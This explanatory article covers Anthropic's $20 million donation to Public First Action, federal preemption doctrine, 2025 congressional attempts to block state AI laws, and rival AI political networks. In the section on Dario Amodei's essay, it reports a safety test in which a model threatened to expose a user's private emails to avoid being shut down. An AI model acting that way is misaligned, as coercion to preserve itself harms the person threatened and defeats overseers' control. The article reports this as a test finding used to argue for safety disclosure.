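# Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

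## What federal preemption is, and how political money reaches an issue

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. The gift was part of a dispute over whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI. According to Anthropic (2026), Public First Action's aims include a robust federal framework and "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". A rival political network, Leading the Future, wants one national standard and lighter regulation, and planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to CIO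 Insider's *Anthropic puts $20 million into a super PAC operation* (2026). President Donald Trump's White House also wants a single standard. The dispute involves a legal doctrine, preemption, and two kinds of organisation that spend money on politics.

### How federal law displaces state law

A company may face both federal and state rules on the same subject. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under that clause. Preemptive statutes are common, and shape the rules for medicines, banks, airlines, securities, car safety and tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by lawyers who work for Congress.

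In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it barred states from making rules on rates, routes or services. The wording matters a great deal because the Supreme Court has given some stock phrases specific meanings, even when they appear in unrelated statutes. Congress can also add a savings clause, which limits a statute's preemptive effect by protecting certain categories of state law (Duke University, 2022). An AI bill might, for example, override state rules on how companies build models but preserve state laws on child safety.

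Courts can also infer preemption where Congress wrote no such clause. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules. The Supreme Court has found this for nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption removes individual state rules, either because a company cannot obey both the rule and federal law or because the rule is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. Obstacle cases are hard to predict because a judge must decide what Congress's purposes were. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected that line of cases as inconsistent with the Constitution.

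In every preemption case, judges look for Congress's purpose, mainly in the text. They sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed on whether it applies to express preemption clauses. A statute can also preempt more than its preemption clause covers. In 2000 the Court held that a federal car-safety scheme blocked state-law claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. Courts could likewise read a statute with a clause limited to AI development as displacing other state laws.

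### Ceiling, floor and moratorium

Congress can decide how much state law a federal statute displaces, and the AI debate involves three main approaches. Ceiling preemption sets a federal standard that states may not exceed. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but allows more protective ones. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not federal rules replace them.

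Suppose one state requires AI developers to commission a safety audit every year, while its neighbour requires one every three years. Congress then considers a federal rule requiring one every two years.

| Federal design | State with a yearly audit | State with an audit every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The yearly rule stands | The two-year federal rule overrides it |
| Ceiling | The yearly rule falls, and developers owe one audit every two years | Developers owe the federal audit every two years anyway |
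| Moratorium alongside the federal rule | Only the two-year federal rule applies while the moratorium lasts | Only the two-year federal rule applies while the moratorium lasts |
| Moratorium without a federal rule | Developers owe no audit while it lasts | Developers owe no audit while it lasts |

If Congress passed the two-year rule and said nothing about state law, a court would have to decide whether the state's yearly rule survived. A developer can obey both laws by auditing every year, so a company that wanted to escape the yearly audit would have to argue that Congress deliberately struck a balance at two years and that the stricter state rule upsets it. Field preemption would reach further than a ceiling on audits. If a court held that Congress had occupied the whole field of AI safety, the state would lose both its audit rule and, say, an accident-reporting rule with no federal counterpart.

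Past statutes have mixed these designs. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California alone seek a waiver, so carmakers faced two standards at most. For nutrition labels, it set strict national rules that states could enforce but not change. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state laws and set a far weaker federal standard. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a historical study for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded from cases like these that when Congress removes state law, it typically puts a federal rule in its place.

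A moratorium that blocks state AI laws without setting federal rules may also be unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains, the Court reasoned that Congress can preempt state law only when it regulates private actors, and may not directly command state governments. Hung (2026) discusses this limit, known as the anti-commandeering doctrine, in an analysis of the ten-year AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025. The line is not sharp. The 1978 airline law also barred state rules while Congress was cutting back its own, so a careful drafter might present an AI moratorium as a right of companies to operate free of state rules.

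### Why a president's order is not enough

Preemption requires a federal law. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court read the phrase "Laws of the United States" in the Supremacy Clause to cover both statutes and regulations that an agency has properly adopted under a statute. The Court had already held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it. In that case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, had tried to make states use its method of calculating depreciation when they set local telephone rates. The FCC believed this would best serve federal policy, but the Court ruled against it because Congress had denied it the power.

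An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Trump signed one on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) says the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". A president can tell the Justice Department to sue states, tell agencies to look for grants they might withhold, and ask regulators to consider rules of their own, but all of these steps depend on Congress or the courts. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge. Conditions on federal grants need authority from Congress, as the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to treat its ban on deceptive practices as a ground for preemption. Legal experts cited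 in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) say Congress never granted that power.

This view extends beyond supporters of state AI laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, considers federal oversight of AI well founded in policy and constitutional law, but still calls Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption".

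### The state laws at stake

Congress has not used that authority. It had passed no comprehensive AI framework by April 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), and its AI legislation has consisted mainly of narrower provisions. Supporters of preemption call the many differing state laws that have appeared in the meantime a "patchwork".

Some of those laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, deal with the safety of frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models. Legislators need a threshold that companies can check, so they usually define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. Companies that only build products on someone else's model don't count, however large they are.

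Other laws concern what people do with AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, medical care or a school place. States have also legislated on chatbots and children, and above all on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a New York University count of 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Few of the 107 laws dealt with frontier models. A clause that preempts only rules on building models would therefore leave most of them in force, while a general moratorium on state AI laws would block them unless Congress wrote exceptions.

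### What a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC may do

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after the section of the tax code on "social welfare" organisations. According to the IRS, the federal tax authority, such a group may make lobbying its primary activity. It may also do some work in election campaigns, as long as that is not its primary activity.

No fixed percentage limits how much political activity a 501(c)(4) may do. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) describes a facts-and-circumstances test based on money, staff and volunteer time, buildings and the purpose of each activity. The IRS proposed firmer rules in 2013, received a record number of public comments and never finished them. Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. The tax on election spending also does little to limit it. A 501(c)(4) owes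 21 per cent of its net investment income or its election spending, whichever is smaller, so a group that spent $10 million on campaign advertising and earned $100,000 from investments would owe $21,000.

Donors to a 501(c)(4) can usually stay anonymous. Since 2020 these groups have reported the size of each large gift, generally $5,000 or more, to the IRS without naming the giver. They must keep the names in their records and show them to the IRS on request.

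A super PAC is a political committee that exists to influence elections. *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, says that super PACs may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks. They may not give money to candidates or parties. They must report their donors to the FEC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden. If a 501(c)(4) gives $5 million to a super PAC, the public filing shows the 501(c)(4), but the people who funded it may not be disclosed anywhere.

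Super PACs buy independent expenditures, which the FEC defines as spending on messages "expressly advocating the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate", without any coordination with a candidate or party. Issue advocacy argues about policy without calling for a candidate's election or defeat. For example, "Tell Senator Smith to vote against the AI moratorium" is issue advocacy, while "Vote for Smith, who opposed the AI moratorium" is express advocacy. Because the two can be very similar, election law has a further category, the electioneering communication, which is a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that names a federal candidate, runs shortly before the election and targets that candidate's voters. It must carry a notice of who paid for it, even if it never mentions voting.

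A 501(c)(4) may also pay for independent expenditures itself. It must report them to the FEC once they exceed $250 for an election in a calendar year, and in the last 20 days before the vote it must report sums of $1,000 or more by the end of the following day (eCFR, *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?*). It may also have to name its donors. The FEC used to require a group to name only those who had given for the specific expenditure it was reporting, but a federal court threw out that regulation in 2018 and an appeals court agreed (FEC, *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW*, 2020). Groups that make independent expenditures must now name everyone who gave more than $200 in a year to influence elections. They do not appear to have to name donors who gave only for public education.

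Public First Action combines the two vehicles. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes it as an advocacy group "with various PACs". Anthropic's gift went to the 501(c)(4), but early coverage confused the two. The headline of Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) named the wrong kind of recipient, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money to back candidates. When the company gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift can go towards influencing any candidate's election. The money may still affect elections indirectly. It can free other donors' contributions for campaigns, and because a 501(c)(4) must keep campaign work secondary, every dollar it spends on policy raises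 the amount it can spend on candidates.

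## 2025: Congress tries twice to stop state AI laws, and the arguments take shape

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's policy on AI, and received more than 8,700 submissions. OpenAI and Google used theirs to ask for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. Republicans in Congress tried twice that year to block such laws and failed both times. Anthropic publicly opposed the first attempt, eight months before its gift to Public First Action.

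### What OpenAI asked for in March

In its 13 March submission, OpenAI (2025) proposed letting AI companies choose to work with a single federal office under the Commerce Department. The office would offer testing on secure government premises, coordinate technical standards for national-security risks and share classified intelligence about threats. In exchange, participating companies would receive liability protections and would not have to follow state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, as saying that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the submission that preemption would need an act of Congress.

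OpenAI argued that state rules held back American companies and helped China, since states could enforce them more easily against American firms than Chinese ones. It also pointed to the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year. Most such bills fail. By November the year's total had exceeded 1,000, while 38 states had adopted around 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats that opposed preemption. OpenAI named only one state measure as an example, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

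Other companies were more cautious at this stage. Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" but did not request preemption, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic mentioned the subject, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

### The House votes for a ten-year moratorium

Two months later, House Republicans went much further than OpenAI had asked. The Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. Democrats on the committee tried to strike it and lost by 29 votes to 24. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Members were also voting on taxes and spending, so the result is weak evidence of how many wanted the moratorium.

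The operative clause would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but those laws would have had no effect for a decade. The House exempted laws that carried criminal penalties, laws that treated AI like any other technology ("generally applicable" laws), and laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI. A state could therefore have sped up permits for AI systems but not attached special conditions to them.

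In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the state laws she thought the clause would block. They included Colorado's AI Act, Utah's rule that certain businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI, and bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis. Seventeen states would have lost the power to enforce a consumer's right to opt out of automated profiling. Prosecutors could still have charged people who spread sexual deepfakes, but victims would have lost the right to sue under laws written for such images. Cantwell opposed the measure and had reason to read it broadly, though she marked some of her examples as uncertain.

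The clause may also have applied to data centres. It defined an AI system to include any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs at least partly on AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned in May 2025 that this would weaken state control over where companies build data centres and how they run them. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report from the 2026 election season by the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, makes the same argument against named Republican candidates. The clause never mentions data centres, but the report points out that the clause's exemption for faster zoning and permitting makes most sense if the clause covered buildings. A court would have had to decide whether it did.

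### Amodei's essay against the moratorium

On 5 June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "too blunt" in a guest essay in the *New York Times*, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and said that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy as a backstop, according to the Reuters report as reposted by the association LeadingAge Ohio.

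Amodei supported his case with safety test results. In one Anthropic test, the company's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user cancelled a plan to shut it down. Amodei compared such tests to wind-tunnel trials, which are used to find faults in an aircraft before anyone flies it. He wanted a federal law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish how they test them, how they reduce risks and how they decide whether to release them.

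Amodei also made a large concession to supporters of preemption. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports his view that states could meanwhile adopt narrow disclosure rules that defer to a future federal framework, and that Congress could override those rules once it set a national standard.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to like this plan, because it already published the information under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules. A legal requirement to publish it would have cost Anthropic little and stopped rivals from saving money by disclosing less. But Amodei noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, so the advantage over its closest competitors would have been small. The plan would also have prevented Anthropic from quietly dropping the practice.

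OpenAI and Amodei both accepted that federal rules could replace state rules on frontier models. OpenAI proposed voluntary cooperation, with relief from state law for companies that took part. Amodei wanted a binding duty on every frontier developer before states lost any power. Both proposals differed from the House moratorium, which would have suspended state AI laws on rents, elections and hiring without replacing them with federal rules.

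### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

The moratorium changed in the Senate for procedural reasons. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Reconciliation bills must deal with spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws deals with neither, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which gives states about $42 billion to extend internet access.

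Cruz first proposed to block states that regulated AI from the whole BEAD fund. A later draft restricted only their access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled in late June that a narrower version could stay in the bill, News From The States reported. In theory, a state could now keep its AI laws by declining the new money.

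Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI doubted that the choice was so free. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted that one subsection of the June draft applied the condition only to new money, but another let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke it, without saying which funds. A state with a $1 billion BEAD grant that accepted another $10 million and later enforced a law on chatbots might have lost the whole $1.01 billion. Cruz denied that the existing money was at risk. Cantwell believed the clause did put the programme at risk, and calculated in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the new fund was only 1.2 per cent of the programme's size. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, said a later revision dealt with nearly all of these objections but left some of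 the wording ambiguous.

Bullock and Arnold also concluded that private companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws. The draft's wording resembled that of the 1978 airline law, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court had let airlines use that law to block state enforcement. A state that took the money could therefore have faced lawsuits from any company it tried to regulate, even if the Commerce Department took no action against it.

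The Senate text also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. According to the Center for American Progress report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, that put at risk laws such as a new Utah statute that treats AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

The US Chamber of Commerce lobbied for the moratorium, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios praised the idea of a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Microsoft, which had not raised preemption in March, now warned of 50 conflicting state approaches. American Edge, a lobbying group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertising to support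 the moratorium.

Opposition came from both parties. More than 260 state legislators objected, as did state attorneys general and most Republican governors. The governors praised the rest of Trump's bill in a letter to congressional leaders, but warned that the moratorium threatened "to undo all the work states have done" against the misuse of AI (Republican Governors, 2025). A senator could therefore oppose the moratorium without opposing the president's main legislation.

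Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to defend her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers from unauthorised AI copies of their voices. The moratorium might have blocked it. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the ban to five years. Several kinds of state law could stay in force, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image or voice, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

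That condition threatened to defeat the exemptions. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary published the same evening, argued from the position of a comma that the condition applied to every law on the list. The ELVIS Act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find it disproportionate and strike down the law that Blackburn wanted to save. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street, disagreed and described the list as a few added examples of laws that were exempt anyway. Even if R Street was right, a company facing a claim under the ELVIS Act would have had good reason to test the wording in court.

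Cantwell argued that the compromise would also block much older laws. Arkansas has restricted automatic telephone diallers since 1981, and its law is not "generally applicable" because it treats a machine differently from a person who dials by hand. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* sets out her objections and lists many other laws.

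Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios (2025). Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99-1 to strike the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

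The 99 to 1 vote, which opponents of preemption have cited ever since, exaggerates their support. By the time senators voted, the compromise had collapsed and the provision's author had given up on it, so a vote in its favour would have achieved nothing. The Center for American Progress, which had campaigned against the moratorium, concluded that it failed because of how it was drafted to fit the reconciliation rules, not because almost every senator opposed a ban.

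### The defence-bill attempt

Supporters of preemption soon renewed their effort. In July the administration's AI Action Plan proposed withholding federal money from states with "burdensome" AI rules. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to try again to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

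On 17 November, Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said that party leaders wanted to block state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to this bill because few of their colleagues will vote against it. Trump backed the plan the next day in a social media post, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China would otherwise catch up (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

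Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, led the campaign with Scalise. They hoped to prevent regulation in New York and California in particular, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules.

Several prominent Republicans spoke out against the plan, including Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, according to a report from *The Hill* reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it a "poison pill". The defence committees in both chambers, which were negotiating the final text, also resisted. On 2 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in". The same day Scalise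 conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, as Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Nine days later Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws.

The public never learned exactly what Congress had been asked to pass. Two days after Scalise's concession, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that the wording was still unclear. Some circulating proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, so the plan may have been milder than the House moratorium. Because its supporters kept the text private, wavering members had no specific compromise to defend.

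*Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, credits the defeat to an unusually wide coalition. Its members included the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, child-safety groups, and people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They disagreed about much else, but all opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws without a strong federal alternative. Transformer predicted that the industry would have to offer more regulation next time. Nathan Leamer, who ran a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had already endorsed a broader federal framework than the industry's allies would have accepted six months earlier.

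Procedure may also explain why both attempts failed. Each relied on attaching the measure to a larger bill that Congress was hurrying to finish, which left little time for bargaining. A separate preemption bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and none came to a vote in 2025. Congress was still willing to legislate on AI, however. The defence act it passed in December had a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

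### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption worry most about the cost of obeying many different laws. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at R Street, told Congress at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads" that AI products become more effective and valuable as more people use them, and that differing state rules split up the market that makes this possible.

In their Carnegie study, Fu and Phillips-Robins accept this argument for the development of large models. A developer spends heavily on research and data centres, then serves each additional customer fairly cheaply with much the same product. Training one model for Ohio and another for California would make little sense. The argument is weaker for laws on how people use AI. A lender already deals with state regulators, and a school can follow local rules without affecting anyone else's.

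There was little evidence of an actual patchwork in 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that conflicting state rules on AI development were plausible but had not yet appeared. Many of the state AI laws counted for 2024 regulated very little. Sixteen states created bodies to study AI, and fifteen set up programmes to fund research. Three states were considering bills on the most advanced models, but the bills would have imposed largely similar duties. OpenAI's submission gave the number of bills but no estimate of the cost of complying with them. Some smaller AI companies also complained about the cost, and even the Center for American Progress acknowledged that their concerns "may not be baseless".

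A related complaint is that one large state could set the rules for everyone. Developers sell nationally, so a company that changes its model to satisfy California will probably offer the same model in Texas, where voters had no say in California's law. Republican supporters of the moratorium often cited California and New York as examples.

Congress acted on such a complaint when it overrode Vermont's law on labels for genetically modified food, less than a month after the law took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions from such cases: a state must have adopted an unusual rule, the rule must be bad, and it must be likely to become the national standard in practice. Vermont's law arguably met all three. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and about half the states were considering their own labels.

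Carnegie researchers concluded in September 2025 that no single state was about to set national policy. Colorado came closest with its unusually broad AI Act, but Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed it, had doubts about it. He supported a federal moratorium to give Congress time to find what his spokesman called "a true 50-state solution", according to IAPP. Other states did not follow Colorado. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its version heavily before passing it.

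That conclusion is now weaker for frontier models, since California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on them. In August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) dismissed fears of a patchwork, arguing that state rules increasingly work as national standards. That would address the complaint about conflicting laws, but it would also mean that a few states are regulating for the rest. This is a problem only if their rules are bad, and supporters of preemption have to make that case law by law.

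The case for federal expertise is stronger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs thousands of scientists. Few state agencies could match either. Fu and Phillips-Robins see a similar need for federal expertise on general-purpose AI models and on extreme risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, because the federal government holds the relevant secrets and can attract specialists more easily. The moratorium would not have used this advantage, since it gave no federal agency the job of checking models. Companies that want a federal regulator may also regret getting one. Critics have long accused both the nuclear commission and the FDA of slowing innovation, and a single national regulator can delay a product nationwide.

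Competition with China was the most prominent argument for preemption in 2025 and the hardest to test. OpenAI's version depends on state rules slowing American developers significantly. Most of the laws that the moratorium would have blocked concerned deepfakes, elections, hiring, rents or government purchasing, and did not affect how quickly a company could train its next model. A bill then before the New York legislature fit the argument better, because it could have delayed new models by forbidding the release of any that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. OpenAI also listed Chinese advantages unrelated to state laws, including the government's power to direct money and energy to AI. Amodei worried about China too, but he wanted export controls on advanced chips and saw no need to freeze state laws.

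### The case for state laws

Opponents of the moratorium pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal law. Many, TIME reported, noted that Congress had passed no significant new technology rules in decades, so a ban on state regulation might mean no AI regulation at all. The Center for American Progress partly blames industry, arguing that large technology companies opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules, then complained about the state laws that filled the gap. Polis replied that a pause would give Congress time to act. But the moratorium did not require Congress to act during those ten years, and companies already free of state law would have had little reason to press for a federal one.

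A second argument concerned harm that was already happening. Parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove the provision. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS. The moratorium would have suspended many state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, which address harms of this kind. This argument gives less support to state laws on frontier models, which mostly aim to prevent disasters that have not happened. Amodei's example of the threatening model came from a test and harmed no one. His argument about speed supports those laws better, because a legislature that has to wait ten years will be too late if the technology can change fundamentally in two.

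Supporters of state laws also say that states can try different approaches and learn from the results. Utah chose light rules and a supervised programme for companies to test new products, while Colorado wrote detailed duties. The best precedent is car pollution, where more than a dozen states adopted California's stricter standards. There were few results to learn from in 2025 because many state AI laws had not yet taken effect, but legislators were already learning from each other's drafts. Texas cut its bill down, and Colorado postponed its law after companies and the governor raised objections.

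Experiments also work better in some areas than in others. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of a school district that decides when teachers may use AI. If the policy fails, only that district suffers, and others can avoid the mistake. But when a state restricts how companies build their models, the experiment affects the whole country.

The most useful evidence for opponents of a freeze is that state laws have often pushed Congress to act. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers at first insisted that no other government needed to follow. They asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. Food manufacturers likewise lobbied for a federal nutrition labeling law after many states had started work on theirs. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most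 likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state laws more than a single federal one. A moratorium would remove that fear and the industry's reason to accept a compromise.

Pressure from the states does not always lead Congress to act, though. The Carnegie study looks mainly at technologies on which Congress did eventually act, so it cannot show how often state laws fail to produce a national one. At least seventeen states had passed privacy laws by 2025, and large companies complained about the differences between them, but Congress still had not agreed on a national law. A company could reasonably fear that the same would happen with AI and that it would face fifty sets of rules indefinitely.

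Both the Carnegie researchers and the *Lawfare* writer suggest that Washington regulate how companies develop large models, where the market is national and expertise is scarce, and that states regulate how people use them. By June 2026 the sponsors of one federal bill were arguing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* for a national standard paired with safety duties and audits for frontier developers. The division between development and use is hard to write into a statute. Colorado's act, for example, covered AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, but it also required their developers to document them and take reasonable care against discrimination. Congress would have to decide whether to treat such a law as regulating the use of AI or its development.

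## August 2025 to January 2026: two rival AI political networks form

In August 2025, weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from Trump's tax bill, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups that supports or attacks candidates based on their views on AI. In November, two former members of Congress founded a rival network around Public First Action. Both networks support Democrats and Republicans and say they want national rules for AI, but they disagree about how strict those rules must be before states lose the power to make their own.

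### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future promised more than $100 million in initial funding in its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Its announced supporters included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The network said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with "those who support that agenda". It started work in Ohio and in New York, California and Illinois, which have since passed laws on frontier models.

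The strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that has worked for more than half of the Republican leaders in Congress. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York.

Leading the Future is a super PAC that funds two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI's purpose as promoting federal rather than state regulation. On 24 November, while House leaders were trying to put preemption into the defence bill, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to CNBC's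 *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

The launch announcement did not describe any rules the national policy should contain. The news outlet NOTUS (2026) called the network's phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Supporters of strict federal rules could have used the same phrase, and Leading the Future gave voters little help in telling the two positions apart.

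Almost all of Leading the Future's early money came from the firm Andreessen Horowitz and the couple Greg and Anna Brockman. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), an FEC filing for August to December 2025, lists $25 million from the firm on 22 August and $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans on 12 September. The filing attributes half of the firm's gift to each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so news reports that each man gave $12.5 million describe the same $25 million.

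The only other contribution was $100,000 from Perplex AI. Perplexity is a government contractor and is not allowed to give to super PACs, but Perplex AI is technically a separate entity, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission.
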